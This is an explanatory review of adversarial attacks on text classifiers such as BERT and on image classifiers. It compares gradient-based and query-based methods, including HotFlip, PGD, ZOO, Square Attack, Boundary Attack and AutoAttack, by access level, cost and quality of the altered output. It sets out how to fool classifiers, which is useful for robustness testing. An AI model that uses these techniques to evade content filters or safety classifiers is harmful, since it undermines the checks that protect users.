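# Gradient-based and query-based adversarial attacks on text classifiers: access, cost and output quality

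## What an attacker can see, what an attack costs and how its output is judged

A text classifier assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or legitimate mail, a favourable or unfavourable review, or one of four sections of a news site. An adversarial attack changes a text so that the classifier gives it a different label but a human reader would not. Researchers call the changed text an adversarial example and the classifier under attack the victim model.

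Adversarial attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces their history through 2004 studies that defeated linear spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently attacked neural networks using gradients, which an attacker can compute from the model's weights. Gradient-based attacks have since become the standard test for image classifiers. For text, however, *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes the mainstream robustness tests as query-based attacks, which only submit texts and read the model's answers. Gradients may add little on text, or they may just be awkward to use there. Telling which requires separating the attacker's access, the cost of the attack and the quality of the altered text, but published comparisons often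 let all three vary at once.

### What counts as an adversarial example

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives a definition that fits most of the literature. Let h be the classifier and x a text with correct label y, which h classifies correctly, so that h(x) = y. An adversarial example is a text x' with h(x') ≠ y and ρ(x, x') ≤ ε, where ρ measures how noticeable the change is and ε is the largest value allowed. Ideally, ρ should capture whether a typical person would still give x' the label y. No formula does that, so every attack uses a cruder substitute.

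*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library for building such attacks, includes an example in which a sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After an attack replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier rated the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

That attack was untargeted, so any wrong label counted as success. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. This is harder when there are many classes, but with only two classes the two kinds of attack are the same. Almost all experiments on text classifiers use untargeted attacks.

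### Levels of access

An attacker with white-box access has the victim model's weights, and so can compute gradients and run the model privately as often as the hardware permits. The NIST taxonomy defines white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge. However, a gradient-based text attack needs only the architecture and the weights. The model's developer has both, and so does anyone who downloads the model if the developer has published them.

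At the next lower level of access, the attacker sends texts and reads back a probability for each class. Attacks that use these probabilities are called score-based, or "soft-label" in many papers. The scores are useful because they can change before the label does. If deleting a word lowers the victim's probability for "positive" from 99% to 80%, the label stays the same, but the attacker learns that the word influences the prediction. A customer of an online classification service that reports its confidence has this level of access.

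In a hard-label, or decision-based, attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label, without scores. Someone who posts comments and watches which ones a filter removes has this level of access. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *LBA* that most commercial services return no scores. If so, this is the access an outsider ordinarily has.

The last kind of attacker has no access to the victim model and must prepare a text without testing it. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, call such attacks blind and rate them poorly, because random misspellings are easy to repel and paraphrases or added sentences may change the correct label along with the predicted one. A better option is a transfer attack, which the attacker prepares on a different model, called a substitute, hoping that the victim has the same weaknesses. The attacker runs the substitute locally and can use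 its gradients without seeing the victim's. Transfer also appeals to attackers who can send only a few queries. *SEP-Attack* (2026) uses transfer because, it says, other black-box methods need a large number of queries.

These levels of access are nested. Anyone with a model's weights can compute its scores and, from those, its labels, so a developer testing its own model can use every attack in the literature. *PivotAttack* (2026) sorts attacks into white-box, soft-label and hard-label according to the access each one requires, which may be much less than the person using it has.

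The value of gradient-based text attacks depends largely on who is using them. Zang and colleagues dismiss them for real attacks because an outsider hardly ever knows the victim model's architecture, let alone its weights. Vassilev and colleagues grant that white-box assumptions are very strong and say the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. Limited access is a good reason to discount the threat from outsiders, though less so where the weights are public, but it doesn't matter when developers test their own models. Gradient attacks are useful to developers if they find failures that query-based attacks miss, or find the same failures with fewer resources.

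### Why a gradient cannot be followed through text

A neural network turns its input into numbers and transforms them layer by layer into one score per class. A loss function measures how badly those scores fit the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for each input number, which gives the rate at which the loss changes when that number alone changes slightly. To compute the gradient, the attacker makes a forward pass, which runs the input through the network to the loss, and a backward pass, which works back through every layer to the input. The backward pass uses the model's weights, so only an attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient.

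An attacker tries to increase the classifier's loss. For an image, the gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel, making some slightly lighter and others slightly darker. The result is still an image, so the attacker can take another step.

Text is made of discrete tokens, which are characters, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector of numbers, called its embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but almost every point in the embedding space corresponds to no token.

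As a toy example, suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "perfect" at (1.0, 0.2) and "spotless" at (0.7, 0.9), and suppose the gradient at "perfect" were (−3, 1). A small step along the gradient leads to (0.97, 0.21) and raises the loss by about 0.1. No word has that embedding, and the nearest word is still "perfect", so rounding to a real word undoes the step. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) reports a practical form of this problem, in which image methods applied directly to text representations produce invalid characters or meaningless word sequences.

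The gradient can still be used to estimate the effect of a whole swap, by multiplying it by the difference between the two embeddings. From "perfect" to "spotless" the difference is (−0.3, 0.7), so the estimated rise in loss is (−3)(−0.3) + (1)(0.7) = 1.6. This estimate may be inaccurate because the gradient gives the slope at "perfect", and the slope may change over the long distance to "spotless". *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses this approximation to rank swaps. GBDA, the attack in the 2021 paper by Guo and colleagues, instead optimises the probability of each token at each position, since probabilities, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts.

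A second difficulty would remain even if tokens were continuous. For images, a limit on how much pixel values may change is a reasonable proxy for whether a person would notice, but text has no comparable limit. Inserting the word "not" is a very small edit, yet it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Readers also notice small changes to text, and a spell-checker may correct them before the text reaches the classifier.

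### The parts of an attack and the size of the search

Morris and colleagues describe any text attack by four components. A goal function defines success, for instance any wrong label. A transformation generates the possible edits, such as swapping a word for a near neighbour in an embedding table. Constraints reject edits that damage the text too much. A search method decides which of the remaining edits to try, and in what order. The query-based attack TextFooler, which produced the "Spotless" example, has all four components. Its goal is any wrong label, and its transformation swaps words for their neighbours. Its constraints require the same part of speech and a similar sentence meaning, and they exclude very common words such as "the". Its search method tries words in order of their importance to the victim.

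Of the sixteen attacks that Morris and colleagues catalogue this way, eight search by word importance. Only HotFlip uses gradients in its transformation, the step that chooses replacement words. An attack can also use gradients in its search method, to rank which words to change first. Two gradient-based attacks may therefore have little else in common.

The transformation and the constraints together fix the search space, the set of all altered texts the attack may consider. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give its size for word substitution. If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, every position has T + 1 options, because the original word may also stay. Multiplying over the positions and removing the one combination that changes nothing gives

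(T + 1)^W − 1.

A 20-word sentence with 5 substitutes for each word has 6^20 − 1, or about 3.7 × 10^15, altered versions. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take more than 100,000 years. A 215-word film review with the same number of substitutes per word has around 10^167 altered versions. Constraints can greatly reduce the number. If the attack may change at most two words of the 20-word sentence, 4,850 altered versions remain.

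Attacks search only part of the space of possible texts. Greedy search tries every substitute at every position, keeps the single best change, and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps the best b texts at each step. Word importance ranking orders the words once, then tries substitutes for one word at a time in that order. Genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation maintain a population of altered texts that they mutate and recombine. The table uses the growth rates that Yoo and colleagues list, with W = 20, T = 5, b = 8 and, for the population methods, 60 texts over 20 rounds.

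| Search method | Growth in queries | At W = 20, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | (T + 1)^W − 1 | 3.7 × 10^15 |
| Greedy with word importance ranking | W × T | 100 |
| Greedy | W² × T | 2,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | rounds × population × T | 6,000 |
| Beam search | beam × W² × T | 16,000 |
| Particle swarm | rounds × population × W × T | 120,000 |

The growth rates omit constant factors, so the last column gives only orders of magnitude. Real attacks also stop at their first success, usually long before they reach those figures.

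A looser search space makes any search method look better. Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search against the same victim classifier on short film reviews, changing only the source of substitutes and the constraints that went with it. The search succeeded on 20.6% of texts with neighbours from an embedding table, 59.4% with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet and 78.6% with substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings. A difference that large could outweigh any gain from using gradients. Yoo and colleagues complain that papers proposing a new search method often change the search space too, which makes it unclear what caused the improvement.

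### The kinds of cost

Papers on query-based attacks report cost as the number of queries, meaning texts submitted to the victim for each example attacked. According to Guo and colleagues' *LBA* study, an outsider must limit queries because services charge for them and because many near-identical inputs may expose the attacker. The study reports that TextFooler averaged 110 queries on reviews of about 20 words and 733 on reviews of about 215 words. Guo and colleagues therefore tested attacks under query budgets, or upper limits on queries per example, of between 50 and 1,000.

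An attacker who holds the weights pays no fee and risks no exposure, but still needs computation for forward and backward passes. A query runs one forward pass on the victim model and gives the exact effect of one edit, while one forward and one backward pass together estimate the effect of every edit at once. For a 20-word text with 5 substitutes per word, the first round of greedy search takes 100 forward passes. The gradient method takes about as much computation as 3 forward passes, since a backward pass usually takes about as much as two forward ones. The gradient estimates are inexact, and checking the most promising ones takes further forward passes.

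Both families also use helper models, which neither count includes. TextFooler runs candidate texts through a sentence encoder to check that they preserve the original meaning. GBDA runs each sample through the victim, a language model that scores fluency and a model that scores similarity, although one network may fill more than one of these roles. The LBA attack also uses helpers to save queries. It scores each proposed text for similarity, grammar and fluency, and submits it to the victim only if it passes a randomised test based partly on those scores. A rejected proposal uses computation but no queries. Memory is a separate limit, and Hou and colleagues single out GBDA for its high memory use.

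Time per example reflects most of the computation an attack needs, at least when everything runs on the attacker's own machine. On short film-review sentences, Hou and colleagues timed the query-based TextFooler at 1.03 seconds per attack, their own gradient-based TextGrad at 3.65 and GBDA, also gradient-based, at 11.44. Query-based attacks are not always faster, since one built on Bayesian optimisation took 9.41 seconds in the same comparison. Timings also depend on the code. Morris and colleagues made one genetic attack five times faster by storing the victim model's earlier outputs instead of recomputing them.

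A query count alone cannot show which family is more efficient. Yoo and colleagues use it as a proxy for running time, which is reasonable among attacks that all spend most of their time querying the victim. It fails across families because it leaves out backward passes, which an outsider cannot run on the victim, and the computation used by helper models. It also gives weight to queries even when the attacker is the developer, who can make plenty of them. A fair comparison holds the search space fixed and reports queries, passes and seconds separately. It also states which examples went into the average. Yoo and colleagues average queries over successful attacks only, so an attack that succeeds only on the easiest texts will appear to need few queries.

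### Measures of success and quality

The attack success rate is the share of attacked examples whose label the attack flips. After-attack accuracy is the victim's accuracy on the test set after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. If the attacker skips texts the victim already misclassifies, the success rate equals the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. Guo and colleagues report in the GBDA paper that BERT-Attack, a query-based method, cut one victim's accuracy on news articles from 94.2% to 10.6%. It therefore flipped 83.6 of every 94.2 correct answers, a success rate of about 89%.

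Neither number measures the quality of the altered text. If an attack changes "good" to "bad" and a sentiment classifier switches to negative, the attack has found no fault in the classifier, but both measures count it as a success. Researchers therefore also report text quality, nearly always using automatic measures.

The perturbation rate is the share of words that the attack changed. Sentence-encoder similarity roughly measures whether the meaning survived. A separate network, usually Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the original and altered texts into vectors u and v, and the score is their cosine similarity, u·v / (|u| |v|), which reaches 1 when the vectors point the same way. Perplexity roughly measures fluency. A language model, usually GPT-2, assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm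 of those probabilities. A perplexity of 200 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, but scores are comparable only for the same texts under the same language model. Some papers instead report the percentage change in perplexity from the original text, and some also report the increase in errors that a grammar checker finds.

These numbers overstate output quality because papers average it over successful attacks only, and a weak attack succeeds mainly on texts that need little alteration. In the *LBA* experiments on news articles, TextFooler with 100 queries per text succeeded 16.1% of the time and changed 6.3% of the words. With 300 queries it succeeded 55.9% of the time and changed 14.4%. The share of changed words rose because the extra queries let the attack succeed on harder texts. To reduce this bias, Guo and colleagues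 leave attacks with much lower success rates out of their quality comparison, and Yoo and colleagues judge quality only on texts that every search method attacked successfully.

Many attacks optimise the same measures that their developers later use to judge them, and this habit is harder to correct than the first. The LBA attack guides its search with encoder similarity, perturbation rate, grammar errors and GPT-2 perplexity, which are also the four quality columns in its main results. GBDA and TextGrad both include a fluency term in the objective they minimise. A good score on such a measure confirms that the optimisation worked, but it is weaker evidence that a reader would find the text natural. Only human readers can settle that, and far fewer studies have asked them.

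### The datasets and the victims

Seven datasets recur. The average lengths are those that Guo and colleagues give in the *LBA* paper.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | news articles | World, Sports, Business, Science/Technology | 43 words |
| MR | short film reviews | positive, negative | 20 words |
| SST-2 | sentences from film reviews | positive, negative | one sentence |
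| Yelp | reviews of businesses | positive, negative | 152 words |
| IMDB | full film reviews | positive, negative | 215 words |
| SNLI | sentence pairs | entailment, contradiction, neutral | two sentences |
| MNLI | sentence pairs from varied sources | entailment, contradiction, neutral | two sentences |

In SNLI and MNLI, the classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A long review gives the attacker more words to choose from and lowers the perturbation rate for the same number of changes, but it also increases the computation needed for any search that tries every position.

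Most of the older experiments use two victim models, an LSTM (long short-term memory network) and BERT. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, with learned gates controlling what is kept and what is forgotten. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is a transformer, so it processes all the tokens together and the representation of each depends on all the others. BERT is first trained to fill in hidden words across a very large body of text. A developer then adds a small classification layer and fine-tunes the model by training the whole network further on labelled examples. Because BERT can fill in hidden words, attackers also use it to find substitutes that fit a given position. In some experiments, one copy of BERT is the victim and another supplies the substitutes.

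## Image classifiers, where gradients became the standard test

A classifier receives a colour image as three numbers per pixel, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. In experiments, they limit either the largest change to any single number or the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. For the first limit, a common value of ε is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

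Three datasets recur in this research. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains colour images in ten classes at 32 × 32 pixels. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, which classifiers usually take at 224 × 224 or 299 × 299 pixels.

### From one gradient step to many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss J for the correct label y, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every number in the image x by ε in that direction:

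x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

If the loss were exactly linear, no other change within the limit would raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues use the linear case to explain why such small changes do so much damage. For a score w·x with n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by εmn. The effect therefore grows with n, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

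Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If all weights have size m and the attacker changes each input by +ε or −ε at random, most of the contributions cancel and the output typically changes by about εm√n. A 224 × 224 colour image has n = 150,528 inputs, so choosing the signs from the gradient changes the output about 388 times as much as choosing them at random.

One forward and one backward pass were enough to make the networks of the time misclassify most altered images. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered MNIST digits at ε = 0.25, and another misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1.

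But the linear account is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) puts the error rate under FGSM on ImageNet at about 63–69% for values of ε from 2 to 32 brightness steps. Making the step sixteen times longer made little difference to the error rate, which is consistent with the gradient describing the loss well near the original image and poorly farther away.

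Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) ),

where L is the loss, α is the step size and Π is a projection that brings the image back within the limit. When the limit applies to each number separately, the projection is simple clipping. Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.500, with ε = 0.031 and α = 0.007. Four upward steps take it to 0.528. A fifth would take it to 0.535, so the projection sets it to 0.531. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the limit and may repeat the whole run from several such points.

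Small steps make the gradient reliable because, on a smooth function, the error of a linear estimate grows roughly with the square of the distance. If the attacker covers the same distance in k steps, each step has about 1/k² of the original error, so the total is about 1/k of it. A word swap cannot be split into smaller steps, so GBDA and TextGrad optimise continuous variables that represent the choice of words.

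PGD could still get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. To see how often this happened, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD would also resist other such attacks. They defended networks by training them on PGD's adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. This defence has held up fairly well. When Croce and Hein (2020) attacked these networks with stronger methods in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, after-attack accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.5% on MNIST and from 47.0% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10.

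### Measuring the gradient through queries

An attacker who sees only scores can still measure a slope by changing one input slightly and reading the result. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate the derivative for input i as

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where f is a loss computed from the victim's scores, eᵢ is a vector that is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere, and h is 0.0001. Each derivative takes two queries. One gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image therefore takes 301,056 queries, and 100 steps of PGD would take 30 million. An attacker with the weights gets the same gradient from one forward and one backward pass.

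ZOO avoids most of this work. It updates 128 randomly chosen input values at a time, and on ImageNet it optimises a 32 × 32-pixel change, or 3,072 numbers, and enlarges it to fit the image. Chen, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 192,000 derivative estimates per image, or 384,000 queries, which took about 20 minutes. The attack succeeded on 88.9% of images against Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network. The gradient-based Carlini & Wagner attack, whose objective ZOO uses, succeeded on every image with changes about a third as large. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, both attacks always succeeded, but ZOO took 3.43 minutes per image and the gradient-based attack took 0.20 minutes.

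This technique requires changing an input by 0.0001, which is impossible with a word, so score-based attacks on text delete or replace whole words.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured slopes along random directions instead of along single inputs. Their estimate is

g = (1 / 2nσ) Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ,

where P is the probability of the class the attacker wants, each uᵢ is a random direction covering the whole image, n is the number of directions and σ is small. Directions that raise the probability get a positive weight and those that lower it get a negative one, so their sum tends to point along the gradient. The estimate is noisy, but PGD can use it. With 50 queries per estimate, the attack can take thousands of steps for the price of one full gradient by ZOO's formula.

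Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05 at three levels of access. The last column shows the cost at $2.40 per 1,000 queries, a price they quote from one commercial image service, ignoring any free allowance.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
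| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

The attack in the last row needs so many queries because it has to estimate a score from labels. To get one score, it adds random noise to the image 50 times and counts how often the victim model still returns the target class. Each gradient estimate uses 50 of these scores, so it takes 2,500 queries.

### Random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) dropped the gradient estimate in *Square Attack*. Their score-based attack first covers the image with vertical stripes, each raising or lowering the colour values by the full ε. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour channel inside it by +ε or −ε from the original, and queries the victim. It keeps the square only if the gap between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival has shrunk. The squares start at about 5% of the image's area and get smaller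 on a fixed schedule.

In untargeted attacks on ImageNet with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, Square Attack averaged 197 queries on Inception-v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16, and failed on at most 0.3% of images. Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, averaged 957, 727 and 394 on the same networks. Square Attack's median on VGG-16 was a single query, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images. These figures are not comparable with the 11,550 queries reported by Ilyas and colleagues, because their attack had to make the network predict one particular class out of 1,000.

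Much of this efficiency comes from knowing how image networks work. Their early layers apply small filters to neighbouring pixels, and a solid square affects many filters at once. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changes over random pixels with random signs, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. A text attacker can also keep whatever changes lower the score, as greedy word substitution already does, but needs different knowledge to choose which changes to try.

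### Following the boundary with labels alone

A small change to a correctly classified image almost never changes the label, so a hard-label attacker learns nothing from it. The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore starts with an image that the victim model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and gradually brings it closer to the original. At each step it moves in a random direction that keeps the distance to the original constant, then takes a small step towards the original. It keeps the new image only if the model still misclassifies it. The attack also adjusts the length of the random move so that about half of these moves produce images that are still misclassified, which indicates that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale.

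The Boundary Attack, which works without the model's weights, produced final images about as close to the originals as those from the best gradient attacks. On ResNet-50, however, it used 1.2 million forward passes per image. DeepFool, a gradient attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary, used about 7 forward and 37 backward passes and found slightly smaller changes. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, the Boundary Attack needed about 15,000 times as much computation as DeepFool. It used that many passes to find the smallest change it could, but Brendel and colleagues point out that it needs far fewer to find a change too small to notice.

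The Boundary Attack discards the results of rejected moves, but *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses them to estimate a gradient. It first finds a point on the boundary by binary search between the original image and a misclassified one. From there it tries a batch of small random moves and records +1 for each that lands on the misclassified side and −1 for each that does not. The average of the moves, weighted by these signs, approximates the gradient's direction. The attack steps in that direction, returns to the boundary by another binary search, and repeats.

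For untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the median Euclidean distance from the original image fell as follows.

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that HopSkipJump matched gradient attacks on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. The comparison favours HopSkipJump because only the gradient attacks were targeted. Its targeted version did not match them within 25,000 queries. An outsider could still make 15,000 queries in a little over eight minutes at the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service then allowed.

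Later hard-label attacks need far fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) avoids the queries that earlier methods used to locate the boundary exactly. To compare two directions, it tries both at the same distance, and if only one flips the label, that one is better. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presents DPAttack, which uses significantly fewer queries than ADBA and succeeds more often. Its tests include limits below 20 queries per image. Success drops at those limits because a warm-up phase alone takes about 15 queries on standard models and 25 on robust ones. Part of the drop from 1.2 million queries is due to an easier goal, since these attacks have to flip the label within a fixed limit on the change rather than find the smallest possible change.

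### When the gradient misleads

A defence can make gradient attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. One simple way to do it is to multiply the network's scores by a large constant before converting them to probabilities. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class 2 points above the wrong one, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 12%. Multiplying both scores by 100 widens the gap to 200 and reduces that probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the standard loss is proportional to this probability, so it also becomes zero. The network still labels every image as it did before, including every adversarial example, but a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

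Defensive distillation, an early defence, worked this way. It trained a network with its scores divided by a constant and removed the division at test time, which made the scores larger by the same factor. According to Brendel and colleagues, the success rate of gradient attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, then returned to nearly 100% once attackers took the gradient of the raw scores instead of the loss. The Boundary Attack uses only labels, so it needed no such adjustment. On MNIST, the changes it found for the distilled network were almost as small as those for the undefended one.

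Defences can also spoil gradients in other ways. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists operations with no usable derivative, randomness that changes the gradient from run to run, and chains of computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) developed an attack technique for each and got around seven of the nine defences that one leading conference accepted that year.

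Query access only partly overcomes gradient masking, because attacks such as ZOO estimate the same slope that a gradient attack computes and also measure zero on a flat loss. Square Attack, which uses random search, works better because its square-shaped changes are large enough to cross flat regions. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, limiting changes by Euclidean distance, a setting where masking weakens PGD. With a limit of 2.5, accuracy was 36.0% after 100 restarts of PGD and 2.4% after one run of Square Attack.

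Randomised defences can reverse the result, because the victim's scores vary from query to query and the attacker must average many of them to tell whether a square helped. Croce and Hein tested a randomised CIFAR-10 defence that was 82.4% accurate on unaltered images. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 78.6% even when it averaged 20 forward passes for each decision, though it ran for only 1,000 iterations. A gradient attack that averaged 20 gradients per step reduced accuracy to 48.8%.

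### AutoAttack and current practice

Since each kind of attack can fail on its own, Croce and Hein combined four into a single test called AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune. Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. One uses the standard loss. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to resist masking:

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

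where z_y is the raw score of the correct class and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss. The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth is Square Attack with 5,000 queries. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

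Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic defended models. For all but one, it found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than ten percentage points. The table shows four of the models: the two by Mądry and colleagues, an adversarially trained ImageNet network, and a CIFAR-10 defence that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020. All figures except those in the second column are after-attack accuracy.

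| Model | Unaltered images | Best single gradient attack | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 63.4% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 98.5% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues | 79.3% | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The first two rows are typical of adversarially trained models for colour images. The gradient attacks find many more adversarial examples, and the query attack finds almost none that they miss. The gradient attacks can also need less computation, since 100 steps of PGD take about as much as 300 forward passes, while Square Attack can take up to 5,000. The last row shows why it is still worth including a query attack. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% accuracy. The two versions of PGD reduced this to 40.0% and 32.3%,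 but Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. FAB did not break any image that the model had classified correctly.

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 186 robust models across the ranking's four tracks. Defences have improved, though slowly. In *Auto-ART* (2026), the strongest of ten CIFAR-10 models from the ranking keeps 70.69% accuracy at ε = 8/255, compared with 44% for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues.

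Some published results are still unreliable, even with a standard test. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) criticize many assessments for using unverified attack code and giving competing attacks unequal amounts of computation. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient attacks under equal conditions. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) warns that weak attacks and masked gradients can make a model look much more robust than it is. The Auto-ART software checks for masked gradients before the main test by comparing white-box and black-box results, using a gap of 0.15 as the warning threshold.

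## HotFlip: choosing a character swap with one gradient

Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced HotFlip in 2017 as an attack that uses a gradient to decide which character of a text to change. They tested it mainly on a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. In one example, the classifier assigned the label "World" with 57% confidence to a report about the South African township of Soweto. After HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier chose "Science/Technology" with 95% confidence.

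### Estimating every swap at once

The classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character present is 1 and the rest are 0. Swapping character a for character b therefore subtracts 1 from entry a and adds 1 to entry b. If J is the loss and x⁽ᵃ⁾ and x⁽ᵇ⁾ are the two entries, the estimated change in loss is

ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾.

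Entry b is 0 before the swap, but the loss still has a derivative with respect to it, because the network can compute a loss for any number there. One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for every character at every position. HotFlip then only has to subtract pairs of these derivatives and pick the swap with the largest difference.

Suppose the loss's derivatives at the last letter of "mood" are 0.2 for d, 0.6 for k and 1.7 for P. Swapping d for k should raise the loss by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and swapping d for P should raise it by 1.5. If the derivatives at the second o are 0.5 for o and 0.9 for P, swapping that o for P should raise the loss by only 0.4, so HotFlip would choose "mooP".

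The first layer of the network multiplies each one-hot vector by the embedding table, so multiplying the difference between two embeddings by the gradient gives the same estimate, as in the earlier example of "perfect" and "spotless". *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses this calculation to choose token swaps that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training another model. In *Make Text Unlearnable*, Li, Liu and Gao (2023) score every word in the vocabulary at every position with a single matrix multiplication.

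### Insertions, deletions and longer sequences

HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of swaps. The classifier stores each word in a fixed number of slots and fills the unused ones with padding. Turning "cat" into "chat" changes a to h, t to a, and the first padding slot to t. HotFlip adds up the estimates for these three swaps. A deletion works the same way, except that the letters move left.

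Adding up the estimated gains of individual swaps would favour edits that shift many letters, so HotFlip divides each total by √(2N), the length of the vector that represents an edit of N swaps. A single swap with an estimated gain of 1.5 scores 1.5/√2 = 1.06. An insertion that takes three swaps, with a total estimated gain of 2.4, scores 2.4/√6 = 0.98, so HotFlip ranks the single swap higher.

One edit is often too few to flip the label, so HotFlip uses beam search to find a sequence of edits, with beam width b and at most r steps. It computes a new gradient after every edit, so each estimate reflects the earlier edits. The score of a sequence is the sum of the estimated gains of its edits.

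HotFlip's beam search takes about br forward passes and br backward passes. A beam search that measured the exact loss after every possible swap would take about brL|V| forward passes, where L is the text length and |V| is the alphabet size. With b = 10, r = 5, L = 200 and |V| = 70, HotFlip needs about 50 passes of each kind, while the exact search needs about 700,000 forward passes. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, HotFlip needs the equivalent of 150 forward passes, about 1/4,700 of the computation for the exact search.

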